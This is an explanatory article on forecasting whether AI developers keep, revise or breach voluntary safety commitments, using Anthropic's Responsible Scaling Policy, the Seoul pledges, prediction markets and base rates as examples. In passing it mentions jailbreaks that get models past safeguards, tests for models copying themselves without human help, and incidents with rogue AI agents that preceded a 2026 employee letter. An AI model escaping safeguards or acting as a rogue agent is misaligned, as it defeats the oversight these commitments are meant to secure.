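# Forecasting whether AI developers will keep their safety commitments

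## What safety commitments are and what a forecast of one says

A safety commitment is a public statement by a developer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that it will, or will not, do something for the sake of safety. Developers promise, for example, to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to guard it against theft, to delay its release if the tests go badly, or to let outsiders check their work. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and the developer usually writes the text and can change it later.

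A forecast of a safety commitment gives separate probabilities that the developer will have kept, rewritten or broken it by a stated date. Making the forecast requires some terms for describing promises and a little probability theory.

### Where commitments come from

The most detailed commitments appear in safety frameworks, which state what capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

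Joint pledges tend to be shorter and looser. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, some of which called for third-party oversight. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that nobody had specified who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. Sixteen companies made a stricter pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

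A chief executive can also commit a company in a single post. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to its systems (quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down*, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly promised the same.

A law can make a safety commitment binding. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each developer still describes its own approach to the risks, but failing to follow it now has legal as well as reputational consequences. Agreements with a government can also be voluntary. In September 2026, several AI companies, including Anthropic, agreed with President Trump to police themselves.

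### Commitment, policy and intent

A policy describes what a company does now, and the company can change it without breaking a promise. A statement of intent describes what the company hopes or expects to do. One document can contain commitments, policies and statements of intent, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does, so a document's title is a poor guide to which is which.

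In that text, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers its models pose and its measures against them. A gap of eight months between reports would break this commitment. The protective measures described in a Risk Report are closer to policy, because Anthropic promises either to keep to them or to report noteworthy changes. It could generally drop an important measure without breaking its word, as long as it reported the change. Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are statements of intent, since the company explicitly calls them public goals and not hard commitments.

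The verb often shows which category a statement belongs to. Anthropic first writes that it will "work toward" a practice of seeking outside review of its Risk Reports, which is intent. It then commits to a full review by at least one outsider whenever a report covers a model above a very high capability threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. A forecaster would miss the commitment by reading only the first statement and might overestimate its scope by reading only the second.

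A company that states a goal has not necessarily promised to meet it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It gave a target date of January 1, 2027 and stated "moderate confidence". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early, though this is its own assessment. If it had failed, it would have missed a target without breaking a promise. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked AI developers' safety practices, urged companies to keep explanations of their plans separate from binding commitments.

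### The if-then form

Many commitments, called if-then commitments, apply only once a stated condition, the trigger, is met. They suit AI because some of its dangers lie in the future, and a developer can promise an expensive safeguard without paying for it before the danger arrives.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the idea with biological weapons. The trigger is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. The safeguard is a package called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It includes classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It also includes security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic began using the package for the relevant models in May 2025.

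In practice, Anthropic found it harder than expected to tell whether the "if" condition had been met. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic writes that it applied the safeguards as a precaution in such cases. Another developer, or Anthropic under more pressure, could conclude from equally ambiguous results that the condition had not yet been met.

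A trigger can also depend on what rivals do. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. AI Lab Watch recommended a similar condition for measures that are expensive and ineffective when only one company takes them. Each developer would promise to act if it is assured that all the other leading developers will act too.

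Forecasting an if-then commitment requires estimating both whether the trigger will be met and what the developer will do if it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the trigger will be met this year and a 30% chance that the developer would then break the commitment. The chance of a broken commitment this year is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. This figure is low more because the trigger is unlikely to be met this year than because the forecaster trusts the developer.

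### Revision and breach

A revision is a change that a developer announces to the text of a commitment, whether or not the commitment had been triggered. A breach is conduct that violates a commitment while it is still in force.

Anthropic has both breached and revised the RSP's schedule for evaluating its models. The first version required an evaluation every three months. On its page of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one round of evaluations in the policy's first year finished three days late. This was a trivial breach, and Anthropic judged that it posed minimal risk. In October 2024 the company revised the policy, issuing version 2.0, which lengthened the interval to six months. An evaluation five months after the previous one would have breached the first version but complies with version 2.0.

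Developers often revise their commitments, and they do so publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Under the current rules, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic then publishes the new text with a record of what changed. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge may also change their approaches if they publicly explain why.

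A revision can strengthen a commitment or weaken it. In May 2025 Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard by narrowing the range of insiders it had to protect against. In April 2026 it tightened oversight by giving the Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. A forecaster who wants to know whether a commitment will get weaker has to ask that specifically, because the text is much more likely to change in some way than to get weaker.

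Breaches are harder for outsiders to detect than revisions. Outsiders can compare two versions of a document on the day the second one appears, but they may learn of a missed test or an absent safeguard only if the company admits it or someone inside reports it. To forecast a revision, the forecaster therefore looks at who can amend the text and what the company would give up by keeping the commitment, while forecasting a breach involves looking at conduct inside the company and who can check it.

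The two events also interact, because a developer that rewrites a promise in time can no longer break it. Take an imaginary developer that has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test. A forecaster might divide the possibilities for the coming year like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| No model fails the test and the promise stands | 60% |
| The developer weakens the promise before any model fails | 25% |
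| A model fails and the developer holds it back | 6% |
| A model fails and the developer releases it anyway | 9% |

The developer has a 91% chance of avoiding a breach, and a 66% chance of both avoiding a breach and leaving the promise intact. If a model fails while the promise is in force, the chance that the developer holds it back is 6 out of 15, or 40%. Any of these numbers could be described as "the chance that the company keeps its promise", so a forecast is of little use unless its author says which one it is.

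### Who makes these forecasts, and for what

Many people enter probabilities on prediction platforms such as Metaculus, where questions have a closing date and written rules for settling them. Elsewhere, most forecasts are in words rather than numbers. After Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development in February 2026, the policy analysts Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the change worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought a pause was unlikely. Their view that a pause was unlikely is a forecast, but it can't be scored because it has no number attached.

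Watchdog groups supply much of the information used in these forecasts. AI Lab Watch compiled a public list of companies' commitments and asked readers to report omissions. Writers on forums and newsletters argue over how far to trust the promises. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

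Employees make the same judgement when they decide whether to join or leave a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He has an interest in saying so, but a recruit who joins for that reason is plainly counting on the practice to last. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 because he feared that the company was acting irresponsibly.

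Governments often choose between relying on companies' promises and passing a law. When the Seoul pledge appeared, Computer Weekly asked the British science ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Stronger grounds for expecting companies to keep voluntary promises weaken the case for making them mandatory. Rival developers also have a stake in whether promises are kept, since a company that matches a competitor's expensive safeguard loses ground if the competitor then drops it. Shareholders have a stake too. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and later that month Amodei described the company's safety delays as costly.

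### Probability, base rates and Bayes' rule

In this kind of forecasting, a probability is how confident a person is in a claim, given what that person knows. Two forecasters with different information can reasonably give different probabilities for the same event. Their forecasts can still be checked against outcomes, because if someone gives a probability of 70% to each of many events, about seven in ten of them should happen.

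Forecasters usually start with the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. A prior is the probability a forecaster holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. The base rate often serves as the first prior, and each updated probability becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

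posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a landlord promises a tenant that he will replace a broken boiler by November 1. The tenants' association knows of 20 similar promises, of which local landlords kept 12. The base rate is 60%, so the prior odds are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. In mid-October a heating engineer comes to measure the boiler. The tenant estimates from past cases that such a visit happens 80% of the time when the landlord goes on to keep the promise, and 20% of the time when he does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and the posterior odds are 1.5 × 4, or 6. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability that the landlord will keep the promise, which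 is 6 / 7, or about 86%.

If mid-October passes without a visit, that is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. It lowers the odds to 0.375 and the probability to about 27%. Suppose instead that the landlord only sends a friendly message repeating his promise. If landlords who keep their promises and landlords who break them are equally likely to send one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the tenant should stay at 60%.

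### The main commitments by date

- July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- September 12, 2023: Eight more companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- September 19, 2023: Anthropic publishes version 1.0 of its RSP.
- November 2023: Four developers agree, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, to open their systems to testing before release.
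- May 21, 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- October 15, 2024: Anthropic issues version 2.0 of the RSP.
- February 24, 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.0, a complete rewrite.
- July 8, 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.4.
- September 12, 2026: Amodei promises to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, and Altman pledges to match him.
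- September 29, 2026: AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.
- November 30, 2026: Anthropic announces a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week delay in training its next one, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

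## Writing a question that can be settled

People can reasonably disagree about whether the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 was a safety pause. If someone had predicted a pause, others could argue that the prediction was wrong because the company only postponed one model. Forecasters avoid this dispute by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer to a question, before they give a probability.

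The criteria need a date, an event that people outside the company can observe, and a judge. "Will Anthropic keep its promise about Risk Reports?" lacks all of these. A better version is "Will Anthropic publish a Risk Report on its website between January 1 and June 30, 2027, in the opinion of a named referee?" People with very different views of Anthropic would nearly always agree on the answer.

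Careful wording can make a forecaster who foresaw what would happen lose the bet on a technicality in the criteria. *Mantic Monday*, a newsletter column about prediction markets, explains the slang word for such a person, "rulescuck". Precise wording can also make a question miss what people wanted to know. For example, anyone can check whether a document has appeared, but a forecaster usually cares more about whether the safeguards it describes are in place.

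### The possible outcomes

A question about whether a developer kept a commitment needs more possible answers than "kept" and "broken." For example, if a developer promises to publish the results of an outside audit of its security within 90 days of finding that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, at least seven outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Kept | The developer reports the finding on March 1 and publishes the audit on May 10. |
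| Kept late | It publishes the audit on July 20. |
| Kept in a narrower form | It publishes on time, but the auditor examined only one of its three data centers. |
| Revised before the trigger | In February, before any finding, it changes the promise from publishing the audit to showing it to a regulator. |
| Breached | It makes the finding, leaves the promise in its policy and never commissions an audit. |
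| Never triggered | No model shows the capability. |
| Impossible to observe | It tells nobody what its tests found, so outsiders cannot know whether the 90 days have begun. |

Whoever writes the question has to say in advance how to count late compliance and revised commitments. In the RSP's first year, Anthropic finished an evaluation three days late, which is a breach on a strict reading but not under a rule that allows a week's grace. It makes sense to count a revision made after the trigger as a breach, because otherwise a developer could escape any deadline by editing the text the day before.

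If the trigger never occurs, the promise hasn't been tested, and counting it as kept would give the developer undeserved credit. The usual remedy is to cancel the question. Cancellation can also help when the answer might be kept secret. *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3 qualifies because of...* is a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, about which kind of risk would first bring a model under ASL-3. Under its rules, nobody wins or loses if Anthropic adopts a policy that keeps the answer secret. When Anthropic later restructured the RSP, the market's creator had to work out which of the new thresholds matched the old category of "autonomy risks".

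Secrecy makes security promises particularly hard to judge. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a model's weights are no safer than the computers of the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic had promised, somewhat ambiguously, to withstand corporate espionage teams. The post contends that this includes teams at those cloud companies, which Anthropic probably could not keep out. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic security executive, responded with a note. The argument that Anthropic broke its promise relies on general knowledge about such companies, not an inspection, so a judge with only public evidence could hardly rule either way.

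### The Habryka–Hubinger market

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the company's month-old RSP on the forum LessWrong against a critic who complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, and pointed to the passage in which Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build bigger models exceeded its ability to comply with the required safety procedures.

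Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, could not see how the security conditions would ever stop Anthropic if it wanted to keep going, because they looked to him like a checklist it could complete whenever it liked. Hubinger answered that Anthropic had to have the measures in place before it had an ASL-3 model, and would have to stop and wait if the model came first. He thought there was a reasonable chance of this happening and suggested a prediction market.

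Habryka opened the prediction market *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them...* on Manifold. Traders buy and sell shares that pay out if the answer is yes, and people read the price as the crowd's probability. The answer is yes if the security commitments led Anthropic to delay scaling, or to delay work on stronger models, for a month or more.

Habryka and Hubinger decide the answer together. If they disagree, Habryka asks Buck Shlegeris to decide, then Nate Soares, Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, moving to the next person if someone declines or does not reply within a day or so. The market ends when Anthropic reaches ASL-4, the next safety level. Hubinger asked for this because a security pause could still happen until then. The market can also end once neither man expects the answer to change, for example because Anthropic has closed or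 RSPs have fallen out of use.

Traders soon found gaps in the question. Anthropic had written in version 1.0 that the framework would "evolve over time", and one commenter asked whether the market covered only the existing commitments or also any that the company might add. Someone also asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the existing ones. Habryka replied that he would resolve the market as "Yes" if the new commitments were more or less strictly stronger and included the old ones. He would resolve it as "No" if many of the changes were not strictly stronger, because the original commitments had not really mattered. Taken literally, the first part of his reply means that the market would resolve as "Yes" if Anthropic tightened the policy but never paused. Habryka presumably meant that a pause under a stronger successor would count, but he did not write that.

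Another commenter thought the condition was too easy to satisfy, because Anthropic might well see dangerous capabilities, stop for a month or two, make a token improvement and continue. The commenter put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%. A question about that kind of pause would be closer to what worried people about the RSP, but it would be much harder to judge, because somebody would have to decide whether the problems had been solved.

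The price was 21% in a copy of the Manifold page from February 2025 and 11% that October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that it was about 0% by April 1, 2026, five weeks after Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the RSP. The market had only 29 traders listed in 2025, so these prices are weak evidence of informed opinion.

A price of about 0% does not settle the question. Manifold listed January 1, 2026 as the close of trading, but the rules set no date by which Habryka and Hubinger must answer. Their end point has also become harder to recognize. The safety levels have shrunk to an appendix of notes in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), so forecasters now have to ask about an "equivalent" of ASL-4, as in FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination before May 21,...*. FutureSearch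 reports that Anthropic declared in a November 2026 stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI research and development, based on expected progress rather than what its current models can do. FutureSearch does not think this is enough for a yes, but two judges could easily disagree over whether it counts as reaching ASL-4.

Habryka's rule for replaced commitments still points to "No", because version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause and did not replace it with a stronger one.

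The choice of judges looks worse now than when it was made. Hubinger works for the company whose conduct he is judging, and Habryka had argued the opposite side from the start, though requiring them to agree partly offsets this. Karnofsky, the third fallback judge, later joined Anthropic and advocated the changes in version 3.0, which is a problem even if he is honest. A question that may run for years needs judges who are unlikely to acquire a stake in the answer, or a rule for replacing those who do.

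### What the price mixes together

The market's price reflects more than how far traders trusted Anthropic, because four things must happen for the answer to be yes. A model must be ready before the security it requires. The commitment to pause must still be in the policy, or in a stronger successor. Anthropic must then pause for at least a month because of that commitment. The judges must also be able to tell that it did, and Hubinger himself was unsure whether Anthropic would announce an internal pause.

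The probability of a yes is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened. The vertical bar means "given":

P(yes) = P(trigger) × P(text survives | trigger) × P(company complies | trigger and text survives) × P(outsiders can tell | all three)

Here are two imaginary forecasters with very different opinions of Anthropic.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
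| A model is ready before its required security | 30% | 90% |
| The commitment to pause survives, given that | 90% | 50% |
| Anthropic pauses for a month, given both | 90% | 50% |
| The judges can tell, given all three | 85% | 95% |
| Probability of a yes | 21% | 21% |

Ana and Ben would both have thought the February 2025 price was about right. Ana trusts Anthropic and expects it to finish its security work in time. Ben expects the work to run late and the company to find a way to avoid the consequences. If they learned that a model was ready before its security work was finished, Ana's forecast would rise to 69% (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85), and Ben's only to 24% (0.50 × 0.50 × 0.95).

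The second factor is easy to get wrong because the text of a promise is probably less likely to survive in years when the trigger is met. Developers have most reason to rewrite a promise when keeping it is about to require a sacrifice. A forecaster who notices that a developer leaves a promise alone in nine years out of ten might enter 90%, which is probably too high. If Ben used 90% where he should use 50%, his answer would be 38%.

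A "No" is even harder to interpret than a "Yes". The market resolves "No" if Anthropic finishes its security work early and never has to pause, but also if it ignores the policy altogether. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. A trader who believed it had done so properly and on time had as much reason to sell as one who believed it had cut corners. The fall in the price is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic breaks its promises.

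People misread high prices too. When the market was at 35%, one participant in the LessWrong debate took the price as a sign that the security commitment might be more concrete than it had looked. But the price could have been the same if traders just expected the security work to run late.

Forecasters can use conditional questions to separate the trigger from the response. Metaculus asked two about autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Its forecasters gave a 3% chance that someone would pause training over a dangerous capability if a language model passed an ARA test before 2025, and a 1% chance if none did. No model passed. Metaculus resolved the second question as "No" and annulled the first, which left the 3% forecast untested.

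### Questions about pauses and joint limits

Forecasters can also leave out the promise and ask only about the act. In the Metaculus question *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models before January...*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model because of dangerous capabilities by the end of 2024. The question resolved as "No" for all three.

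The successor was Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all...* (2024). The answer would be yes if, before January 1, 2026, at least one of the three announced that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training...* repeats the original criteria, under which the length of the pause did not matter. The forecast was 2.5% in a copy from June 2025, with 85 forecasters, and 0.1% in November. None of the three is known to have made such an announcement in time, so the answer under the criteria is no.

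Some of that fall occurred because less of the year remained. If forecasters had thought a pause equally likely in every month, a 2.5% chance over the last seven months of 2025 would have left about 0.7% for the final two. Their forecast was 0.1%, which suggests they had also come to think a pause less likely in any given month.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work over safety concerns after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its training too. These announcements came more than seven months after the Metaculus deadline, so a forecast of 0.1% was right for that question but would have been badly wrong as the chance that developers would ever pause.

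If the deadline had been later, a judge would have struggled to decide whether the pauses counted. OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks), but only when it was meant to prepare models for release. Anthropic's pause covered training environments that it considered higher-risk. Both companies chose what to pause by type rather than size, so neither pause meets the question's wording.

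But OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, and the criteria don't define "certain size". If that run was the only one planned above some size, holding it back paused every run above that size. Anthropic's November delay in training its next model raises the same problem, and six weeks would be long enough because a pause of any length counts. "No" is still the more natural reading, since neither company announced a general limit on size, but a trader who bet on "Yes" would have had a reasonable argument.

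None of these pauses would do much to support a yes resolution in Habryka's market, which requires the security commitments of October 2023 to be the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of an open letter by AI company employees. The employees were responding to a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. A judge would struggle to show that the October 2023 policy, which Anthropic had since replaced, caused any of the pauses.

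A promise Mowshowitz made in April 2026 has a similar problem. He said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Seven months later Anthropic announced its six-week delay, and Amodei has called the company's safety delays costly. Mowshowitz had not specified how long or how costly a pause had to be, so it is unclear whether this one meets his condition.

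Questions about joint action have more conditions that can fail. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing...* (2023) concerned a promise by the developers to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. The forecast was 10% in an early copy of the page and 0.5% on November 2, 2025.

The closest thing to it was the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers had signed it by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies within hours. The letter would not have counted even with a later deadline, because the question required three companies and only two had endorsed it. The signatories also did not promise to limit anything themselves, but asked the American government to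 help build the means of slowing AI down if that became necessary.

It is often better to ask about each company separately than to ask one question about several. One copy of Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior before...* (2024) shows forecasts of 50% for Google DeepMind, 25% for Microsoft and 1% for Baidu. A single figure for the industry would have hidden these differences.

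### A rewritten question

Anthropic still makes some commitments that do not depend on its competitors. One that Williams and Freund describe is to maintain at least ASL-3 protections when models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The protections include classifier guards, access controls and security controls. A forecaster could rewrite "Will Anthropic keep this promise?" as the following question.

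*What will happen during 2027 to the commitment, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, to maintain at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons?* The question covers every model that Anthropic offers to customers and treats as having reached such a threshold, even if only as a precaution. The judges choose the first outcome that applies:

1. Breached: Anthropic, a regulator or an outside reviewer of a Risk Report states publicly that a covered model was on offer for more than seven days without one of the three protections, while the commitment was in force and no exception in the policy applied.
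2. Kept late: the same, but for seven days or less.
3. Revised: Anthropic publishes a version of the policy that removes or weakens the commitment.
4. Kept in a narrower form: Anthropic reports that it has exempted some customers from one of the protections, under an exception that the policy allows.
5. Never triggered: Anthropic offers no covered model in 2027.
6. Kept: Anthropic publishes at least one Risk Report during the year that describes all three protections for every covered model.
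7. Impossible to observe: none of the above.

Three judges decide by majority on January 31, 2028, using documents published by then. None of them may work for an AI developer or own shares in one. If a judge acquires such a tie, the other two choose a replacement. A new version of the policy counts as the same commitment if the judges find it at least as strong as the old one.

Traders in Habryka's market had to guess which text applied and how a rewrite would affect their bets. This version specifies both, and it sets deadlines for both Anthropic and the judges. Finishing the work early and ignoring the promise no longer produce the same answer, and nobody has to establish why Anthropic acted as it did.

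The clause about precautions comes from a dispute in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without firmly concluding that the model needed them. Traders in Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3 before the...* could not agree on whether the company had announced that a system was ASL-3, and the market was still open in October, at 89%. Another Manifold market on nearly the same question had resolved as "Yes" on May 23. The rewritten question resolves according to how Anthropic treats the model, which both sides of that dispute could see.

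Picking a commitment that Anthropic already has to honor also makes the first factor in the product close to 1, so the forecast depends more on the company and less on the pace of AI. The subject is less dramatic than a pause in scaling, however. A lapse that nobody reports would also go uncounted, because a finding of "kept" depends on Risk Reports that Anthropic itself writes. A forecaster who gives "kept" a 90% chance is predicting what the public record will show at the end of January 2028, and can consistently believe that the chance of unbroken protection is lower.

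## Setting a starting probability from past commitments

The imaginary developer promised to publish an outside audit of its security within 90 days of finding that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks. To set a starting probability that it will publish on time, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate.

The promise fits into several classes. Of the 20 companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, 11 (55%) had done so by about the deadline. But when researchers looked for public evidence that AI companies were protecting their models' weights as promised, the average company scored 17%. Moving from 17% to 55% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6, stronger than the heating engineer's visit in the boiler example.

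### Choosing a reference class

A useful reference class consists of past commitments that resemble the new one in how much the developer gives up by keeping them, how easily outsiders can see the result, and whether anything has triggered them. How much the developer gives up probably matters most. Writing a safety framework takes a few employees some months, while holding back a finished model can lose the market to a competitor, so a developer that reliably writes frameworks may still not hold back a model.

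Narrow reference classes match the case better but contain few examples. Only a handful of developers have ever promised to pause, so one more company going back on its promise would change the rate a lot. Forecasters can calculate rates for several classes and choose a starting probability between them, nearer to the rate for the class that best matches the case.

They also have to decide which of the seven outcomes in the previous section count as "kept", and whether to calculate the base rate for single items or for whole companies. In the White House study described next, the base rate is 53% for a single item, averaged across companies, but 0 out of 16 for a company satisfying every item.

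### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest count. It scores the 15 companies that made the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The eight commitments include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights, labeling AI-generated images and publishing reports on what models can do.

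The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One commitment, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two authors separately scored each company on each indicator, for 480 scores in all, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

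Companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though only five months had passed since it signed.

Companies did best on labeling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%, but this average is inflated by companies that make no such models and passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average there as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit 17%. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

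Cost and self-interest explain some of this pattern. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only Anthropic showed that it had a program for detecting insider threats, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found insufficient public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A zero could therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. This ambiguity matters most for security, because a company can have good reasons not to describe its defenses. If companies did the work but never published it in a third of the cases scored zero, the true average is about 69%.

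The scores can also be too generous. The researchers credited companies for steps in the right direction even when the companies also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, since a company might have done the same work without promising to.

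For a forecast about a leading developer, 53% is probably too low. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Several of the lower-scoring companies mainly build products on other companies' models, and some of the commitments are a poor fit for them.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

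The Seoul pledge is easier to score, because anyone can check whether a document exists. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 organizations, including those that joined later. Their frameworks were due at the next summit, in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. The law firm Freshfields says the companies also agreed to release details of their risk thresholds before that summit.

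METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a copy from about that time, sorts the 20 signatories as follows:

- **Published a framework:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was only a draft.
- **Published something short of one:** IBM, which summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.
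- **Published nothing:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

That makes 11 out of 20, or 55%. Excluding xAI's draft would lower the rate to 50%, while counting IBM's and Samsung's documents would raise it to 65%.

For forecasting, even 55% may be too high, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before they signed in Seoul. Of the other 17 signatories, 8 (47%) published one. But some companies had less time than others. The UK and Republic of Korea governments last added names to the official list on February 7, 2025, three days before the summit.

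Few companies that missed the deadline caught up. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, and the only addition was NVIDIA. xAI said in its draft that it would publish a revised version within three months, by May 2025, but didn't publish one until August 20. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a developer will soon make up for a missed deadline.

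Some developers wait until the last moment to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025, so a forecaster who concluded in January that they wouldn't, because nothing had appeared yet, would have been wrong about all four.

The Seoul record provides little evidence about whether companies will keep the most important part of the pledge, the promise to hold back models that are too dangerous. Publishing a framework is easy and slightly improves a company's reputation. No comparable list exists of models that crossed a threshold and what each company then did. Some laws now require large developers to publish frameworks, so the Seoul rate underestimates how often companies covered by those laws will publish one.

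### The pledges to pause

Developers have a worse record on their more demanding commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or canceled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI.

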